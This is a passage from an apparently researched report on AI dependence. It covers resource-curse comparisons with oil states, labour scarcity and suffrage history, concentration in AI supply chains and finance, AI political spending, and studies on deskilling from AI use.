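*Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023), by the economist Luis Martínez, studies how officials in Colombian municipalities used property taxes and oil royalties. A municipality's property tax revenue jumps when the authorities update the land register, and its royalties rise and fall with the world oil price. Neither change depends much on how well the mayor governs, so Martínez could compare their effects. Extra tax revenue improved schooling, health and water services more than the same amount of royalties did. Higher royalties also led to more cases of misconduct by mayors and senior officials.

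These studies support a modest version of the claim, that people watch tax money more closely and officials spend it better. Part of the Colombian result could be because royalties vary a lot from year to year and are hard to plan around. If the feeling of having paid matters, a government could preserve some of that feeling by giving people an income and then taxing what they spend, though neither study tested this.

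### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Oil states have distributed their income in very different ways. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. A budget rule limits what the government normally takes out to the fund's expected return, currently 3 percent a year, or about $9,000 per person. But Norwegians also pay high taxes, and oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Norway therefore shows how to manage a windfall well, but not how a government behaves when it can do without its people's taxes.

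Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022. The following year, the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the legislature's annual budget, like other spending. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised much larger payments, but the legislature did not fund them in full. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaskans can vote, and no government has abolished the dividend, but it competes with schools and other services for the same money.

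Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle controlled the money.

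Irwin and colleagues claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are both in the United Nations Development Programme's highest category of human development, based on income, schooling and life expectancy. Some Saudis are poor, and the government publishes little about them, but there is no sign that they are a majority. The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where the university survey ENCOVI found that more than three quarters of people were in extreme poverty in 2021. But that poverty followed an economic collapse, and oil had earlier helped to pay for decades of Venezuelan democracy.

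Eibl and Hertog argue that Gulf monarchs built generous welfare states when they faced a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. *The Intelligence Curse* objects that a ruler can take back such concessions, and that AI surveillance could remove the threat. But Oman's welfare state has lasted half a century, even though the government defeated the rebels in the mid-1970s. Fear of revolt may still have played a part. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits.

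In the Gulf states of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work. They receive few of the benefits that citizens do, and for decades many could not change jobs without their employer's permission. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that states look after the people they need. The economy needs foreign workers as a group, but an employer can easily replace any one of them from abroad. Citizens receive their benefits because of their citizenship, although the economy could manage without most of their work.

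### When workers became scarce

The opposite happened when the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and the powerful suddenly needed workers more. The English government tried to hold wages at their old level by law, but employers competed for workers and pay rose anyway. Serfdom had almost disappeared in England by 1500. In Poland, Prussia and Bohemia, however, lords tied peasants to the land over the following centuries and demanded more unpaid work.

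A shortage of workers can lead to either free wage labour or serfdom. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that lords have more to gain from forced labour when free workers are expensive. Suppose a plague raises a peasant's wage from 10 to 16, while a serf costs 8 to feed and 5 to guard. Before the plague, a free worker costs 10 and a serf costs 13, so the lord pays wages. Afterwards, a free worker costs 16, so the lord prefers serfs. But if serfs can easily escape to a nearby town, guarding one might cost 12, bringing the total to 20, and the lord is again better off paying wages.

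*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, models two opposing effects of labour scarcity. Scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, which encourages coercion, but it also gives workers better places to flee to, which discourages it. In the 1970s, the historian Robert Brenner instead emphasised the ability of western European villages to resist their lords collectively. Historians still disagree about which of these factors mattered most, and about how much eastern lords gained from selling grain to the west.

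In either account, workers gained freedom only if they could leave or resist. Planters in the American South depended heavily on enslaved people and gave them no rights. Being needed therefore does not by itself give people power, which weakens the case that it protected them in the past. A state that did not need people's work would also have no reason to force them to work.

### The vote and the mass army

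Historians and economists also disagree about why elites shared political power. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation, the threat of revolution, has some direct support from Britain. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck's *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) found that English constituencies near the "Swing riots" by farm workers were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, a year before Parliament widened the vote.

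Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico gave a different explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argued that most of the elite benefited from a wider vote because it led politicians to spend less on favours and more on public services. Suppose a town has ten voters and a budget of 100. A candidate needs six votes and can promise those voters favours worth about 17 each. This candidate beats a rival who promises clean water worth 12 to everyone, even though the favours average only 10 across all ten voters. If the town has 100 voters, a candidate needs 51 votes and can offer each of those voters only about 2. The candidate who promises clean water now wins, and the original ten voters get 12 each instead of an average of 10. Britain's crowded cities badly needed water and sewers, and local governments spent much more on them as the nineteenth century went on.

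Each explanation may be right about different reforms, but neither fits every case. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 although they were not threatening a revolution. If Lizzeri and Persico are right, an elite could have a reason to keep elections even when it no longer needed anyone's work, but only if it used the same public services as everyone else. A family whose robots supplied clean water and guarded the house would gain little from better services in town.

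States also needed people for their armies. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied taxes in 20 countries over two centuries. They found that mass mobilisation for war raised taxes on the rich a great deal, while wider voting rights did little by themselves. In the United States, the top rate of income tax rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the wartime increases to a sense that if the government forced ordinary men to fight, it was only fair to make the rich pay more.

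Scheve and Stasavage argue that earlier wars also cost a lot, but governments that fought them without mass armies did not tax the rich nearly as heavily. This counts against the simpler explanation that governments taxed the rich because wars are expensive and the rich have money. Fear of revolution is harder to rule out, because the Russian Revolution also took place during the First World War.

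Scheve and Stasavage expect governments to find it harder to justify high taxes on the rich now that modern weapons have made mass armies unnecessary. The United States ended conscription in 1973, and its top income tax rate has since fallen from 70 to 37 percent. But public social spending in OECD countries rose from around 15 percent of output in 1980 to around 20 percent in 2019. Governments kept supporting citizens they no longer needed as soldiers, though they still needed most of these people as workers and taxpayers.

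### How AI differs from oil

If a government drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies, its budget, like an oil state's, would hardly depend on whether ordinary people prospered. No rich democracy is close to this today. All corporate taxes together made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, which suggests watching for budgets that start to resemble those of oil states.

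But oil states have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks. If AI could do their jobs, a government might neglect its people with less risk to itself than any oil state has faced. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to train people for other work, as Saudi Arabia has tried to do through its Vision 2030 programme. Governments that relied on AI would not have that reason, because AI would not run out.

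Another difference is that an oil state can sell its oil to foreign buyers even if its own people have no money, while many AI companies would sell to customers at home. Beblawi argued that rent from inside a country cannot last without a vigorous productive sector to pay it. If that sector still consisted largely of people, the government would have a reason to keep them productive. But if AI systems did the producing and mostly sold to each other, the sector could thrive without people. A country that exported AI services would be closer to an oil state from the start.

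The countries most likely to lead in AI also have different political systems. China is not a democracy, so the evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power is more relevant there. The United States had elections and courts long before AI, as Norway did before oil. *The Intelligence Curse* cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. That is encouraging for older democracies, although Norway's voters kept working and paying taxes after the country found oil.

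## Present-day data: how far economies already rely on a few AI suppliers

No official statistic measures how much a country depends on AI, whereas an oil state's budget shows how much it depends on oil. The nearest substitutes are figures on users, revenue, market shares and investment. By these measures, AI is spreading fast and very few companies supply it, though people still do most of the work in the economies that use it.

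### What the usage figures count

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in the eight months to summer 2026. Every business is counted once, so a café that drafts its menu with a chatbot counts as much as a software company whose product would not work without AI. OpenAI's count of weekly ChatGPT users, which was more than 900 million in February 2026, likewise includes anyone who asked a single question that week.

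Coding figures come closer to measuring production. Google's finance chief said in February 2026 that AI agents wrote about half of the company's code. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's new code in May. Nobody outside the companies has checked these numbers, and engineers still decide what to build. Google and Anthropic also own their models, so unlike their customers, they don't depend on a model supplier that could cut them off.

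AI companies often quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales up the latest month or quarter to a full year. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion annualised, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI's figure is less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a Reuters source who put it at $50 billion in October and said the company expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Liu and Mishra's *Who’s paying whom?* mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had suggested.

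None of these figures measures exit cost, which depends on the next best option. Revenue can even fall as dependence grows. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If customers then ran 50 percent more tasks, they would pay 10 percent less while relying on Claude for more of their work. Interruptions such as the outage of September 2026 are more informative, because customers have to use whatever alternative they have.

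### Concentration from chips to models

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated.

The table applies the index to late-2025 estimates from the research group Epoch AI (chip design), the analyst firms TrendForce (chipmaking) and Synergy Research (cloud computing), and the investment firm Menlo Ventures (models). The scores include only the suppliers in the table, so the true values are higher.

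| Layer | Largest suppliers | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia over 60% | 3,600 |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC about 70% | 4,900 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 28%, Microsoft 21%, Google 14% | 1,400 |
| Models sold to businesses | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,800 |

These shares are only a rough guide. The cloud figures cover all cloud computing, not just AI, and Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic. The chipmaking figure probably understates how concentrated the supply is, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. TSMC in turn needs lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build.

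Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs its models on chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If Nvidia raised its prices, Anthropic could shift some work to the others. But TSMC makes the main chips for all four companies, so a blockade of Taiwan would affect them all.

Anthropic also sells much of its AI through the largest cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. All three also build or sell competing models, and Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own products.

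### How far behind the open alternatives are

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take it back. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models therefore roughly measures how good an alternative they are.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about a year behind the most advanced models, and in 2025 it estimated about three months. In 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, to be about eight months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so these estimates do not show that the gap has widened.

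The cost of a lag depends on what the user does with AI. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year with the best closed model and earned 95 a year with the best one from eight months ago, which open models now match. Switching to an open model would cost it about 5 a year, plus the cost of moving. But if the firm earns 5 a month from a service that only the newest models can provide, it would lose all of that income until open models caught up, or 40 over eight months. Competitors that kept the better model might also win over its customers permanently.

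An open-weight model still needs chips to run on, so it does not help a firm whose cloud provider cuts it off. A copy that nobody updates also falls further behind newer models, so users depend on developers to keep publishing them.

### Where the compute is

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset and China had 15 percent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the exact shares are uncertain. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found that the main public cloud companies had AI chips in only about 30 countries.

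A firm in a country without such chips can usually rent them abroad and notice little difference day to day. But the country is in a weaker position in a dispute, because a foreign government can order the provider to stop renting to it. Its universities may also be unable to check companies' claims about their best models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* adds that compute helps companies build better models, which bring in revenue to buy more compute, so latecomers struggle to catch up.

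Hosting data centres gives a country only some of the control it lacks. Liu and Mishra describe a data centre that Firmus plans to build in Batam, Indonesia, where Nvidia has agreed to spend up to $30 billion over six years as a customer. Indonesia could tax or regulate the site, but the contract reserves capacity for Nvidia, an American company.

A country with little compute may still have bargaining power if it controls a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain where a few actors can deny others something they need. The Dutch government, for example, can block exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, places the largest AI firms in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Most countries have neither much compute nor a comparable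 chokepoint.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Another BIS bulletin, *Circular relationships among AI firms* (2026), by Jon Frost and four co-authors, measures how often AI companies invest in their own trading partners. According to Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé*, they studied 1,246 firms and found that 55.2 percent of the funding these firms received between 2021 and 2025, by value, came from other AI firms. In a broad sample of US companies, only 3.3 percent of customer-supplier relationships also involved an ownership stake. For computing and infrastructure, 15.2 percent of customer-supplier relationships came with financing.

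The bulletin calls a deal circular if the investor and the recipient also trade with each other. Circular deals made up 16.1 percent of deals between AI firms by number and 46.4 percent by value. The value figure includes the full size of each circular deal, not just the money that returned to the company it came from. If a chipmaker puts $1 billion into a customer's $10 billion funding round, the whole $10 billion counts as circular.

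In one such deal, in February 2026, Amazon said it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and the rest subject to conditions, as Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026) reports. In the same agreement, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

Suppliers have ordinary reasons to make such deals. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* explains that a supplier can see how quickly a customer uses up computing capacity, so it knows more than a bank about whether the customer can repay. The deals also make the supplier more dependent on the customer. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose both an investment and a large customer, so it has a reason to keep OpenAI running.

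The ties make it harder for everyone else to find an independent alternative. A business might use Claude and keep ChatGPT as a fallback, but Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in the developers of both. A supplier in difficulty could cut funding and capacity for both at once. *The AI investment race*, a BIS study, models companies that overinvest as they compete for a few dominant positions. In the model, one firm's failure can spread to others, especially in a concentrated network. Something similar happened around 2000. Lucent and Nortel had lent telephone companies the money to buy their equipment, and they suffered when those customers could not pay.

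### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in spending commitments in an amended filing, almost all for computing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the largest are about $161 billion in equipment leases linked to the chip company Broadcom, and commitments of $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion to Amazon.

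According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, an earlier draft of the filing listed Anthropic's planned spending as at least $518 billion, with about 80 percent non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic's exit costs are therefore high too, although its suppliers also rely on the payments.

Anthropic has about $69.8 billion in payments due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualised revenue. It expects these costs to total about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $116 billion a year after the first year. Revenue would have to grow by about 70 percent to match that average. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments to cover a shortfall, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging growth by one year could bankrupt a company like his.

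Anthropic's customers could keep access to its models even if the company went bankrupt. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after those costs. Most of the rest of the bill went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A new owner would have good reason to keep the existing models running, though it might raise prices or stop developing better ones.

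### Growth, pensions and public budgets

An economy can come to depend on AI companies before it depends on AI to produce things. Building a data centre adds to national output before anyone uses it, though statisticians subtract the value of imported chips. Shivam's *BIS flags AI spending boom as growing threat to global financial stability* reports that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) considers AI the biggest single support for world growth over the past year. The five largest cloud and data-centre companies are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI across 2025 and 2026. If they stopped, builders and equipment makers would lose orders, even in places where hardly anyone used AI.

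Economies also depend on AI companies through share prices, because people spend more when their investments rise. The BIS counts this among the reasons that growth held up. Many people own AI shares without having chosen them, because their pension funds track a stock index. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds would buy up to 30 percent of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If a pension fund had 30 percent of its money in AI companies and their shares lost half their value, its members would lose 15 percent of their savings.

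Governments share in the gains through taxes on profits, salaries and share sales. California's Legislative Analyst's Office wrote in November 2025 that enthusiasm for AI was lifting the state's income tax receipts, and warned that this might not last. A state that commits such revenue to schools or health care would have to cut that spending or borrow if AI shares fell.

Debt increases the danger. In November 2026, the Bank of England put the largest data-centre companies' financial exposure to AI at more than $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. Earlier that year, another BIS bulletin, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), described the risks to financial stability as moderate but predicted that companies would rely increasingly on borrowing.

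This financial exposure does the most harm if AI disappoints, while dependence on AI for goods and services would be greatest if AI succeeded. Evidence of financial exposure is therefore not evidence of that dependence.

### What has happened to work

Most households still live on wages. The US labour share in business outside farming fell to 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. (This series also leaves out government and is calculated differently from the 60 percent figure given earlier.) But the share has been falling gradually since about 2000, long before many firms used AI, so the record low is not evidence of an AI effect.

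The clearest warning sign is in young people's employment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. In their August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement. But among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, employment was 19 percent below that of their peers.

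The cause of the gap is disputed. The original 2025 study compared workers within the same firm, so a firm that shrank all its departments equally would not produce the gap, but a shock to junior programmers everywhere would. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, then cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and beginners are an obvious group to cut because they take time to train. Vacancies for programmers started falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

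Other studies find little effect on the labor market. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent on either. But their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long programming tasks alone. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet was new.

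A gap that starts with beginners fits both a temporary hiring slump and the first stage of the "pyramid replacement" that Drago and Laine predict. One test is whether firms in exposed fields start hiring beginners again when borrowing is cheap and sales are growing.

### Political spending

Two networks of political committees spent money from the AI industry on the US congressional elections of November 2026. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First favours stricter rules, and Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that the network's Public First Action group had raised. OpenAI and Anthropic stress that the networks are independent of them, according to the Los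 Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. These totals may still rise, because committees file further reports after the election. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives over $180 million, but that figure counts donations from AI companies, executives and investors, not all of which the groups had spent. Adding up every committee's payments would also count some money twice, because committees pay each other. Leading the Future's central committee paid out $52 million by mid-October, of which $47 million went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*.

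AI money was a modest part of the total. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's main committee spent $166 million.

The election results are weak evidence of whether the money worked. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. By late October, only 5 percent of direct spending by AI committees had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis in The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises.

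The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for Congress, which Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost by 39 percent to 35 even though his side spent more. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a committee in the Leading the Future network spent $8.3 million opposing him, and one backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. Nobody can know what the result would have been without either campaign.

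Campaign Legal Center argues that election money also affects which laws politicians support in office. A legislator who has watched an $8 million campaign against a colleague may decide not to propose an AI law, and spending records would not show that decision. Researchers could test part of the claim by comparing how members of Congress backed by the networks vote on AI bills with how similar members without that backing vote. They would have to account for the networks choosing candidates who already agreed with them.

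## Experiments and field studies: whether people keep the skills to do without AI

A firm may be free to stop using AI but unable to manage without it because its staff no longer know how to do the work. In the first section's example, when staff forget these skills, the firm's exit cost rises from 60 to 80 if there is no rival supplier. Experiments show that people often learn less when AI gives them the answers. The evidence that experienced people lose skills is much weaker, and there is very little evidence on how fast people regain them.

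People who have lost a skill need a different remedy from people who never learned it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of a skill someone once had, and suggests bringing back the practice that AI displaced. People who never learned the skill need a teacher who still has it.

### Learning with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored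 17 percent lower on a later test that everyone took without AI. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 percent more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half could use an AI assistant that would write the full solution on request. All of them took a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, and those who'd had the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the others, a large effect of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Having the assistant did not save a significant amount of time on the tasks.

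The four people who left all the coding to AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated programmers may have asked better questions.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a skill most adults already have, using a newer model, GPT-5. In one of their experiments, 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with AI for the first 11. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had been able to use it got 71 percent right, compared with 77 percent for the others. The gap was wider in an earlier experiment, 57 against 74 percent, but part of it may have come from how the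 researchers excluded weaker participants.

Everyone in the larger experiment had solved at least one simple fraction problem beforehand, and they are very unlikely to have forgotten fractions in 15 minutes. More likely, they had missed some practice and some had stopped trying. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers got 65 percent right, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints, and they also skipped more problems. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so the experiment cannot show how hard people would try in a real emergency.

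Other trials found that AI helped. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to AI raised participants' scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they later worked without it. Most of the gain lasted at least a week, mainly among people who had asked for explanations. But in a trial by Barcaui with 120 people, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

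Fan concludes that this evidence does not support any claim about whole populations. The trials are small, and AI companies with records of millions of conversations do not test what their users can do alone. One learning platform does test its users, and across 3.2 million interactions, results on supervised tests fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while results on unsupervised tests rose. That pattern would fit students using AI to do their homework, but FutureEd notes that the working paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

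Employers may not notice if their staff learn less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people scored higher with AI than they did once it was gone. A manager who judges staff by their AI-assisted work could therefore overestimate how well the firm would cope without AI.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The main field evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The clinics switched the AI on only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it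 in about the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before they began using AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes in those months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also dropped the most, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published objections, including that doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

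Lost skill does not easily explain another result from the Polish clinics. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was below the rate before the clinics introduced AI, even though the AI should have made up for any lost skill. Different patients or busier doctors could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI, although the drop in the rate without AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

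Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused and motivated when working without it. If so, their performance might recover quickly once they knew the AI was permanently gone.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

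| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results without AI changed significantly between the first and last phases. The margin of error for all 13 doctors together allows for a drop of roughly four percentage points, but not one as large as in Poland. The evidence for the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

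In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) also found no decline in adenoma detection in examinations without AI over three years. Only half of the examination rooms had AI, so doctors probably kept working without it, which may have kept them in practice. The three studies give little reason to think that experienced doctors quickly forget how to find adenomas, but none tested doctors who had relied on AI for every examination for years.

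### What happened to pilots

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the everyday work that keeps people ready for emergencies. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews the later research. In simulator tests that Stephen Casner and colleagues published in 2014, airline pilots had kept their skill at controlling the aircraft by hand better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of where they were.

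A 2016 study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots found that recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. This suggests that a long career does not protect a skill that someone rarely uses. But pilots who are good at flying by hand may also choose to do it more often.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

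### Recovering skills and keeping a reserve

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, and nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. A reactor operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty.

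None of the evidence that Gan and Gan review establishes how long people need to recover a skill after relying on automation. Relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time, as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed with lists of syllables in 1885, but nobody knows how much faster it would be for work that AI has taken over.

Researchers also have little evidence on whether regular work without AI prevents the loss of skills. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a field study of cancer clinics, several people who plan radiation treatment said they had become slower at working without AI. One doctor had an untested personal rule of preparing at least one plan a week without it to stay in practice.

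An organisation also needs enough skill to last until new training takes effect. Suppose it needs a skill level of at least 100, loses a tenth of its skill every month after the AI fails, and gets no benefit from new training until the fourth month. It would have to start at about 137, which would fall to 123, 111 and then 100 over the first three months. In an interruption as short as Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, people would have to rely almost entirely on skills they already had.

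In Gan and Gan's model, even a well-run organisation might let its skills decline. A better checking tool makes human checkers less useful while it works, so paying for them to practise seems less worthwhile. In their numerical example, an organisation with the best tool catches 99.3 percent of errors while the tool works but only 21.5 percent when it first fails. With the weakest tool, it catches 86.8 percent and 75 percent. Most of the gap after a failure closes within ten periods, because staff start rebuilding their skills at once.

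If staff kept enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during any failure, the organisation's costs would rise by about 15 percent with the best tool. With the weaker tools, costs would not rise, because staff would practise enough anyway. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from real organisations.

### How organisations forget

An organisation can lose a skill even if no employee forgets anything, because people retire. Firms train replacements by giving beginners the simpler work, which AI can often take over first. Fan cites economic models of this problem and studies that found falling junior employment at firms that adopted AI. Whether AI caused the fall is still in dispute, and the technology is too new for anyone to have seen a resulting shortage of experts.

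Such a shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 30 experts, three retire each year, and training a new one takes ten years. If the firm stops hiring beginners today, those already in training will keep the number of experts at 30 for ten years. After that, the number will fall by three a year. If the firm waits until then to hire beginners again, its last expert will retire just as the first new beginners finish training.

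The firm could hire experts from competitors instead, but only if some competitors still train them, and each competitor has a reason to leave that expense to the others. Young people who expect AI to do the work may not train for it either, which Kulveit and his co-authors call anticipatory disinvestment.

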